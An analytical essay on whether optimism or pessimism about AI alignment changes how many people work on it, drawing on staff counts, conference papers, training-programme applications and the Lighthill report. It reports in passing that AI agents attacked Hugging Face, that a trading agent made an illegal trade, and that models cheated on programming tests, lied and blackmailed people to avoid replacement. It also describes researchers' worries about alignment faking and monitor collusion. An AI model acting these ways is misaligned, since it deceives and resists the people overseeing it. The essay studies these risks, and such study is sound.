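In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other, and the company told the rest of the team that it was reassigning them. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to the promised computing power. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promised 20% meant an equal amount each year or very little until the fourth year.

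Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

Fortune (2024) reported that more people left over the summer, including Collin Burns, who had led research on whether models trained on easy tasks behave well on harder ones, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Losing hope in alignment was not Leike's reason for leaving, and he went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in April, said he had lost trust in its leaders. Their explanations concern the company's priorities and conduct, which can drive away people who are optimistic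 about alignment as easily as those who are pessimistic.

OpenAI's public promise of computing power for alignment research may have made some departures more likely, because its researchers could see how much less they were getting. A company that had promised nothing might have given them the same amount without causing as much resentment.

Some of the research continued after the team was disbanded. In July 2024 OpenAI researchers published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which thanks Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theories about future ones. Leike kept pursuing the original plan at Anthropic. In 2023 he had hoped to have the automated researcher mostly finished in three years, and in early 2026 he wrote that it was "in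 sight". OpenAI's four-year deadline is not until mid-2027. Leike told Filan that the company would have to tell the public if it missed its goal, but it no longer has the team that set the goal.

OpenAI has since supported outside researchers without promising a solution. It gave money to the Alignment Project as a hedge in case today's methods fail. In April 2026, it announced a five-month fellowship for people outside the company to work on safety and alignment (OpenAI, 2026). A funder who is unsure what will work has as much reason to recruit people as one who expects success.

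### Leaving because alignment is going well

In 2023 OpenAI said a concerted effort could solve alignment. By late 2025 some researchers were making the stronger claim that existing methods would probably be enough. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he is fairly convinced of this. He sees models getting better at doing what their developers intend, whereas older theories predicted that harder training would make them pursue goals of their own.

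Garriga-Alonso discusses an experiment in which an AI trading agent made an illegal trade under pressure from its managers. He thinks the agent reasonably inferred that the managers wanted it to. When its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, it almost never misbehaved. In another experiment, using a lie detector in training cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He adds that nobody has seen models plotting to take over the world in their written reasoning, although they aren't yet smart enough to hide such plans.

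The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts against part of this argument, because the agents misbehaved despite having some idea of what people wanted. But people discovered the attack, and Garriga-Alonso expects developers to learn from failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls down. The attack weakens his claim that models follow clear instructions more than it weakens his claim that people will have time to correct them.

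Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job in December 2025, according to Transformer, is the clearest example of someone leaving because of optimism. But he didn't think everyone should leave. In an online exchange with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, he said that Hubinger and his colleagues should keep going while "the rest of us" did something else. He thought the world would be in terrible shape if everybody quit.

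His departure therefore depended on his belief that others would solve alignment without him. He also kept some ties to the field through his work with MATS. His list of more important problems includes bioterrorism, stopping anyone from seizing permanent power, and giving models a more detailed account of human values. Many people would call some of that AI safety, and the last item is close to alignment.

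His advice would be dangerous if too many people took it. Suppose alignment needs 500 researchers and has 600. A hundred can leave without harm. But if 300 read that the field is on track and each decides to leave, it will no longer be on track. Each of them needs to know how many others are leaving, and they can't learn that from an essay about the behaviour of current models.

### A lower estimate and a different kind of alignment

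David Dalrymple put the risk at more than 70% in 2022, at 5–8% in January 2026, and below 5% in *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Since GPT-2, he had asked each new model his own questions to see whether it was becoming wise. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4 surprised him by answering them well.

His explanation is that models learn a general distinction between good and bad from human writing, and start out slightly on the good side. Training that follows written principles then makes them better, he says, while rewarding them for passing automatic checks can make them dishonest. He argues that companies have a reason to prefer training that follows principles, because misaligned products don't sell.

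Nobody else can easily check the evidence that changed Dalrymple's mind. He calls it so empirical that "I can't even transfer the evidence", and urges people to question the models themselves. But the introduction to the interview acknowledges that a model that had only learned to imitate wise-sounding people might pass the same test.

By April 2026 Dalrymple had left as director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Nora Ammann now leads. ARIA had moved money away from part of the original plan before he published his revised estimate, and he gave up the plan's central premise mainly for a pessimistic reason. His departure is therefore not a clear second case of an optimist losing interest in alignment.

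That premise was an international agreement on using powerful AI safely. Dalrymple stopped expecting one after Reuters reported that China was trying to build its own advanced chip-making machines. He argues that even if China fails, its leaders have enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down. He now thinks it is too late to prevent rogue AI. He hopes instead that a larger number of aligned systems will form a coalition against it, using mathematical tools from his old programme to prove things to each other.

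Dalrymple is still working on alignment. He wants developers to train models to be wise rather than obedient, and to have a model judge its own answers instead of rewarding whatever passes an automatic check. He also names five dangers that make up the remaining risk, including biological attacks, a military first strike and competition for land between farms and solar power. Better alignment would do little to reduce some of these. Dalrymple's continued interest suggests he wants more from alignment than avoiding extinction, because added effort achieves little when success is nearly certain, and someone so optimistic might otherwise look for another problem. He does care about how future AI systems will live and what kind of world they will build.

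### Becoming more hopeful and staying

Leike has been publicly optimistic about alignment since 2022, though his optimism has varied. In early 2025, new models cheated on programming tests, lied to users and, in experiments, blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. This made him nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he says the memo didn't age well. Adding a fairly small amount of suitable training material had reduced the rate of behaviour such as blackmail to almost zero in Anthropic's tests, and the rate had stayed there.

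Leike worked on alignment while he was nervous and continued after he became more hopeful than he had ever been. Yudkowsky said he tried a little less hard once he thought the chance of survival was close to zero. Two cases are too few to generalize from, but Leike's shows that someone can grow more optimistic without becoming complacent, even when the optimism rests on evidence that existing methods work.

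Optimism about what AI can do might still affect how many people an organisation hires. Leike reports an informal poll in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. For a team of 20, that is two to five people. Their answers weren't a plan to cut jobs, and more productive researchers might also be more worth hiring. But a manager who expects AI to do most of the research soon has less reason to spend two years training a beginner like Ruth.

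Leike also says that much work remains. His team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of tasks whose answers are hard to judge, and made little progress. Deciding which alignment research is worth doing is one of those tasks. He thinks researchers can work around this by letting AI try many ideas and replicating the most interesting results. A reader objected that closely related models would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human research groups work independently and can catch each other's.

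Leike warns that the work still has to be done, because "knowing how to do it is not enough to win". He also expects AI research to speed up as AI does more of it, which could leave little time to align superintelligence. His optimism is therefore a reason to hurry, though someone who read only the essay's hopeful subtitle could easily conclude that there is no need to.

### Whether the hard part has started

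Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he accepts most of the optimists' evidence. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned, and would find it hard to choose between trusting the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and those of a typical person. But he doesn't think we can infer from this whether alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine or the Apollo programme, because people can still check what current models do.

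In early 2024 Hubinger described three ways training might produce a dangerously misaligned model, and he returned to them almost two years later.

| How a model becomes misaligned | Chance of a catastrophic problem (early 2024) | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict human writing is enough to make it misaligned | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training brings out a misaligned "persona" | 10–15% | Has happened, but in forms that are easy to detect |
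| Training on long real-world tasks rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Researchers have barely encountered it |

The last possibility worries him most. An AI system trained to run a company for years would do better if it gathered money and influence and avoided shutdown. If it developed long-term goals, it might pretend to be aligned so that further training wouldn't change them. In late 2025 developers were only starting to train models on tasks like this, so the models' good behaviour provided little evidence about how such training would turn out.

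Garriga-Alonso replied that each aligned model can help people supervise the next one, which will be only slightly smarter. Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope, and that the current level of investment was working for now. But he worried that a misaligned model that helped design its successor could align that successor to itself instead of to people. He added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch problems.

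Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger disagree mainly about whether the next problem will be harder than the last one. If it's similar, Garriga-Alonso can safely leave it to the companies. If it's harder, as Hubinger expects, the field will need people who have already been working on it, because it can't train experienced researchers in a few months. Hubinger wants researchers to study the hard cases now, for example by deliberately building models with hidden faults and testing whether anyone can find and fix them. He thinks this would also produce the evidence needed to convince others to invest in the problem.

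Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on alignment at OpenAI, gave a mixed assessment in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* in March 2026. The best news, in his view, is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use them to monitor each other. He says this has let alignment keep improving even though people can no longer supervise everything themselves. He warns that if models started to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

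Barak rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He thinks the remaining work needs many rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and that companies will use AI for increasingly risky purposes in the meantime. He has made speeding up progress on alignment the main aim of his technical research. But he says the worst news is that governments and other institutions aren't preparing for AI, so a reader who trusts his judgement might have more reason to go into policy.

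### Who becomes complacent

If optimism made people complacent, we might expect researchers to leave and funders to cut back. Garriga-Alonso did leave, but we know of no large funder that has cut its alignment spending because it thinks the problem is nearly solved. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants after its staff decided that experiments had become more tractable. According to *Have we already lost?* (2026), most of the safety teams that companies and governments had in 2024 still exist, and many have grown.

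This is only weak evidence that optimism doesn't cause complacency. The teams might have grown faster if everyone had been more worried, and we can't tell from their size whether optimism led other people to choose another field. The evidence that optimism attracts people is no better. Kahn and Fortune name many people who left OpenAI, but nobody who joined because the company had called alignment solvable.

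Complacency could do more harm among people who have never worked on alignment. Leike told Filan about a situation he wanted to avoid: a company has a powerful model that is "probably fine", some experts are still worried, and each week's delay costs a billion dollars. The company might wait a week or two, but if the experts' tests remain inconclusive, it will find it harder and harder to keep waiting. An employee who reads that alignment is nearly solved can add to the pressure without quitting, by no longer objecting to the release.

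Dalrymple describes a similar effect on governments. He thinks countries could easily agree not to build superintelligence if everyone knew that building it carried at least a 50% risk of catastrophe. He also thinks the perceived risk has been falling since about 2024, and that as it falls, some countries would rather race than have everyone slow down. He may be right, but he also blames China's efforts to make its own chip-making machines, and we can't tell from his account which mattered more.

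Researchers can't prevent this by hiding good results, because others need them to choose methods. Leike proposes measuring alignment much more accurately. If a company could show how often its model misbehaves and how often its tests would miss it, regulators and its own staff could debate those rates, which would be more useful than debating whether the model is probably fine.

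## What the growth figures can and cannot show

If Yudkowsky's posts drove many people away from alignment, or OpenAI's promise of a solution drew many in, the size of the field might have changed noticeably afterwards. Counts of staff, conference papers and applications to training programmes all rose steeply after 2022, with no distinct change after any particular statement. But these counts are rough enough that quite a large effect could go unnoticed.

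### A headcount in which nobody gets hired

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, which is growth of 26% a year. The curve he fitted to the years 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year.

In 2025, McAleese listed 70 organisations and used each one's website, LinkedIn and published work to guess how many technical safety staff it had. He then used that number for every year since the organisation was founded, so the series shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers as far back as 2010. He explained this method to a reader who remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI in 2015, a year for which the series shows about 50.

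This series gives each organisation the same headcount for every year it is included, so the total changes only when an organisation enters or leaves. OpenAI is counted as 15 people in every year from 2016 onwards. Its Superalignment team had about 25 people when the company disbanded it in 2024, but neither the team's creation nor its end changes the total. If half of Anthropic's alignment researchers had quit in despair in 2022 and the company had replaced them by 2025, the series would look the same.

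The doubling from 300 to 600 people comes from comparing two counts that McAleese made in different ways. If we add up the people at the organisations in his 2025 table that existed by the end of 2022, we get 386 for that year instead of 300. Growth from 386 to the 604 people he counted in 2025 is only 16% a year. The two figures for 2022 differ by 86 people, so even if Yudkowsky's posts had driven away a fifth of the field, the loss would be smaller than our uncertainty about the field's size.

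The same problem affects any apparent surge. McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 people for 2025, and he found 120 more. The field may have grown faster than expected after 2022, but he had also added organisations missing from his earlier list. Another reader noticed that his revisions to past years always went up, and suggested that the true number today might be 50–100% higher than his count. That estimate may be too high, since part of the revision came from his change of method.

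His figures for policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose even faster, from about 100 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2025. Some of this growth came from governments reacting to progress in AI. Of the 500, 85 work at the European AI Office and the British and American government institutes, none of which existed in 2022 and all of which would have needed staff whatever anyone believed about alignment. So the increase alone doesn't show that other people went into policy because they despaired of alignment research, as MIRI's leaders did.

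In October 2026, Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact said that something like two to three thousand people work full time on "trying to make AI go well". McAleese's total for 2025 was 1,100, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from growth and how much from Erwan's broader definition.

### Papers at machine-learning conferences

Conference papers have dates, so counting them avoids the main flaw in the headcount. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three largest machine-learning conferences, by their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety.

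| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, the sharpest break in any of these series, but the timing fits several possible causes. Researchers submitted the 2024 papers between September 2023 and May 2024, and probably started most of them during 2023. Someone who read *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, spent a year learning the subject and then worked for a few months on a first project could have submitted it in September 2023. An experienced researcher impressed by OpenAI's Superalignment announcement in July 2023 could have made the same deadline or the next one. So could someone who started studying chatbots because ChatGPT came out in November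 2022.

It's too early to see any effect of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book came out in September 2025, the same month ICLR 2026 closed to submissions, so only the ICML papers in the 2026 figure could reflect it, and those were due about four months later.

Judging by the kind of work that grew, ChatGPT is the most plausible of these causes. Nearly half of the safety papers are about interpretability or alignment training, and many others are about getting models to misbehave or stopping them from doing so. Capable chatbots gave academics something to test, and people outside the field cared about the results. A researcher who studies why a chatbot gives out bomb recipes may be worried about extinction or may just have found a good topic, and her abstract will probably read the same either way. Only 34 papers are about scheming and deception and nine about control, partly because researchers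 on these topics often publish reports and blog posts instead.

Most of the growth has also come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a verified link to one of these organisations or their funders. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers with available full text had one. The true 2026 share is somewhat higher, because the search missed perhaps a tenth of the links. Nine papers are also too few for a reliable baseline. But the number of papers without a known link rose from four to about 800. Many of the researchers who wrote these may never have read the forums where people argue about whether alignment is solvable, so those arguments can hardly explain what they chose to work on.

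This also helps explain why the series grew at different rates. Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's headcount doubled, while the number of safety papers rose fifteenfold. Academics who each write one safety paper a year add a lot to the paper count without adding to the headcount.

### Applications to training programmes

Applications should respond to a statement faster than jobs or papers do, because people can apply within weeks of changing their minds. MATS has the longest record of applications. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) and *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* give the numbers for those two cohorts, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* covers the later ones. The Summer 2023 figure is an estimate from the cohort's size and its 33% acceptance rate.

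| Cohort | Applications | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | About 90 | 31 |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 60 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | About 120 |

MATS was short of money as well as mentors in 2023, so the number of places it offered is a poor measure of how many people wanted to do alignment research. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who run MATS, puts annual growth at 80% for applications from prospective fellows and only 25% for "deployed research talent". At those rates, applications would rise almost sixfold in three years, while the number of researchers would roughly double.

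Applications to MATS grew most between the summers of 2022 and 2023, when they rose about fivefold. The rise in the year after Yudkowsky's pessimistic posts is some evidence that they didn't scare people off. But applications would still have risen if his pessimism had put off a hundred people while other things attracted five hundred. MATS also advertised the 2023 cohort more widely, including on a YouTube channel about AI safety, though it hadn't seen a large influx from this before applications closed.

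OpenAI announced Superalignment between the MATS application periods for summer 2023 and winter 2023–24, and applications fell by 7%. They also fell in the next two winters, by 26% and 11%, so the first fall is not good evidence that optimism makes people complacent. By winter 2023–24, MATS had also cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. Some people who would have applied to MATS may instead have gone to one of the two programmes that Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, was running that winter.

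The 52% rise in MATS applications from summer 2025 to summer 2026 can't be confidently attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which came out in between. The application deadlines were 18 April 2025, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025), and 18 January 2026. By the second deadline, MATS had also shortened its form so that most people could finish in one or two hours, according to *Applying to MATS* (2026), and a shorter form attracts people who are only mildly interested.

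The two MATS figures may count different groups of applicants. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, its author says that MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who completed the first stage of the application for summer 2025, and about 7% of those who completed every stage. The cohort had 98 people, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, so about 2,300 must have completed the first stage. The 1,454 in the table therefore seem to be the people who completed every stage, while the 2,210 for 2026 seem to include everyone who completed the first. If so, interest in MATS may not have grown in the months around the book's publication.

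MATS began running three cohorts a year in 2026, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). This will make future comparisons harder, because applicants who would once have waited for the summer can now choose the autumn.

BlueDot Impact's courses are a larger and easier first step. BlueDot says it trained 400 people in 2022, 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, but these numbers depend on how many courses it runs. At the start of 2023, it relied entirely on word of mouth and could launch a course only every four or five months. By the end of that year, it could launch one every month with the same number of staff. It also added courses on governance and biosecurity. With five times as many places on offer, BlueDot could have trained many more people in 2024 even if public interest hadn't changed.

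### What else happened in those months

The early statements came at the start of an eventful period.

| Date | Event | Possible effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| April and June 2022 | Yudkowsky's two posts | People leave, join or move to policy |
| November 2022 | FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapses | The field loses a large new funder, and some people lose their grants |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Millions of people try a capable AI system, and researchers get a new subject |
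| March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | The risks get worldwide press coverage |
| May 2023 | Heads of AI companies sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction | Concern about AI becomes more respectable |
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces Superalignment | Optimists join, or others decide the problem is in good hands |
| November 2023 | Britain and the United States announce AI safety institutes | Governments create new jobs |

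FTX failed less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. If applications had stayed flat that winter, we wouldn't know whether neither event had affected them or whether a loss of funding had cancelled out a gain in interest. With one figure a year, we can't separate the effects of seven events in twenty months.

Suppose Ruth, the insurance statistician, signed up for a course in the summer of 2023. By then she might have read *AGI Ruin*, used ChatGPT at work, seen the open letter on the news and heard that the British government was hiring. If someone asked her which of these had changed her mind, she would probably name the one she remembered best.

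AI progress can prompt statements like the Superalignment announcement and also lead people to join the field. Growth can itself cause optimism, because a larger field produces more results that encourage people like Jan Leike. Annual figures are too coarse to show whether the optimism or the growth came first.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how easily we could get the sequence of events wrong. A MATS fellow in summer 2025 polled the other fellows and found that a significant minority seemed to have preordered it. A survey a year later might find that alignment researchers were far more likely than other computer scientists to have read the book. This would look like evidence that the book had recruited them, although those fellows had joined the field before reading it.

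Selection effects can look like changes in belief. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* complained that by the end of a recent MATS programme, half the participants couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. Others thought this was exaggerated, and one suggested a reason why later cohorts might be less worried. The first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years and had been waiting for such a programme. Once they had been through it, MATS had to recruit people newer to the subject. Average concern would then fall from one cohort to the next even if every individual became more worried.

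### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill's report on AI is the best-known case of a pessimistic statement that supposedly shrank a field. The Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, asked Lighthill, an applied mathematician, for the report and published it in 1973. He approved of practical work on automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he had little hope for the research that was supposed to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. According to the usual story, his report destroyed British support for AI and helped start the first "AI winter", a period in which funders in several countries lost faith in the field.

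The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM). He says the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory, the most important in Britain. An overview published with *Lighthill 1973 Report* (Lighthill, 1973) says the council wanted an unbiased view, but mentions that Edinburgh had been pressing for an American computer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) cites another historian, Jon Agar, for evidence that Lighthill was given strong guidance about what he was expected to find. If Haigh is right, a wish to cut funding led to the pessimistic report, and a graph of funding before and after 1973 would mislead us about which caused the other.

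Haigh also doubts that the field shrank. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or 23% a year. American funding did become harder for the leading laboratories to get, but Congress had passed a law in 1973 that stopped the military's research agency from paying for work without a direct military purpose. Many legislators were worried about the military's influence over universities after Vietnam, a concern unrelated to whether AI was possible.

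SIGART's growth is weaker evidence about Britain, since it was an American group and joining a society is much easier than getting a research post. A researcher who lost a grant in Edinburgh could still have paid the subscription. The membership figures show that interest in AI continued after the report, but they don't show that British researchers were able to keep working in the field.

Martin Lam, a former civil servant, thought Lighthill's report did have an effect (Lam 1990, *Lighthill 17 years on*). He had sat on a government board that chose which research to support, and had served on a jury in the same period. In both, he found that well-meaning people who didn't know what to think were grateful to anyone with a strong opinion. He believed the report had influenced the scientific establishment in the same way, especially the great majority who never read it. In his view, knowing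 that the report was against AI was enough to settle decisions that could otherwise have gone either way.

Lam was reasoning from his own experience and had no records of the decisions. But if he is right, a pessimistic statement can strongly influence a funding committee while hardly affecting how many people are interested in a subject. Alignment also depends on a few funders, so their decisions may show the influence of Yudkowsky or Leike better than a graph of the whole field would. Lam also suggests that Lighthill's forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling, because researchers might have made more progress if his advice hadn't held them back.

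### A test that could settle it

Better records would help a little. BlueDot teaches both AI safety and biosecurity, so it could compare weekly applications to the two courses before and after a well-known statement about alignment. Suppose applications for AI safety rose from 100 a week to 130, and those for biosecurity from 40 to 48. Biosecurity grew by 20%, perhaps because BlueDot had been advertising. The same growth would have taken AI safety to 120, so we could attribute at most ten of its 30 extra applications to the statement. Even that estimate would be wrong if pessimists about alignment moved to biosecurity, or if a new AI model came out in the same week.

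A randomised trial avoids these problems by assigning readers to articles at random. The trial suggested earlier, which compares a recruitment article that is hopeful about research with one that is doubtful, would show which brought in more applicants, but not whether the hopeful article had attracted people or the doubtful one had put them off. For that, the organisers would need a third group, whose article described the same danger without saying whether research would help. At 3,800 readers per article, the trial would need 11,400 people, more than BlueDot has trained in some years.

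The organisers could quote real researchers so that the articles reflect views people actually hold, such as Leike in the hopeful one and Yudkowsky in the doubtful one. They should also ask a random sample of readers how much they think doubling the field would help. If the articles don't change the answers, the trial hasn't tested the effect of beliefs about tractability, even if applications change.

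Students who receive different articles may discuss them, so it would be safer to give everyone at a university the same one. The trial would then need more students, because students at the same university resemble each other. With 100 students at each university, even a correlation of 0.01 between them would double the number needed.

MATS could run a cheaper pilot with people who have started applying. In summer 2025, about 64% of the 2,300 people who completed the first stage went on to finish the application. If MATS had randomly sent each of them a hopeful or a doubtful message, it would have had a good chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points in the share who finished. But people who have filled in the first form have already decided that alignment might be worth their time, so the pilot would miss anyone who had given up before applying.

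Neither trial would work for grantmakers, because there are too few of them. A funder could instead ask each committee member to privately record an estimate of a project's chances before and after the discussion. Over a few hundred grants, it could see how often one confident person changed everyone else's minds, as Lam thought Lighthill had.

When the organisers of a trial check on people a year later, they should also record what those people do outside AI safety. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping MIRI recruit at workshops. The participant whose mind the commenter most clearly changed seemed uninterested at first, but by the end said they had decided to work on AI safety. A few months later that person quit their job and went to OpenAI to make AI more capable.
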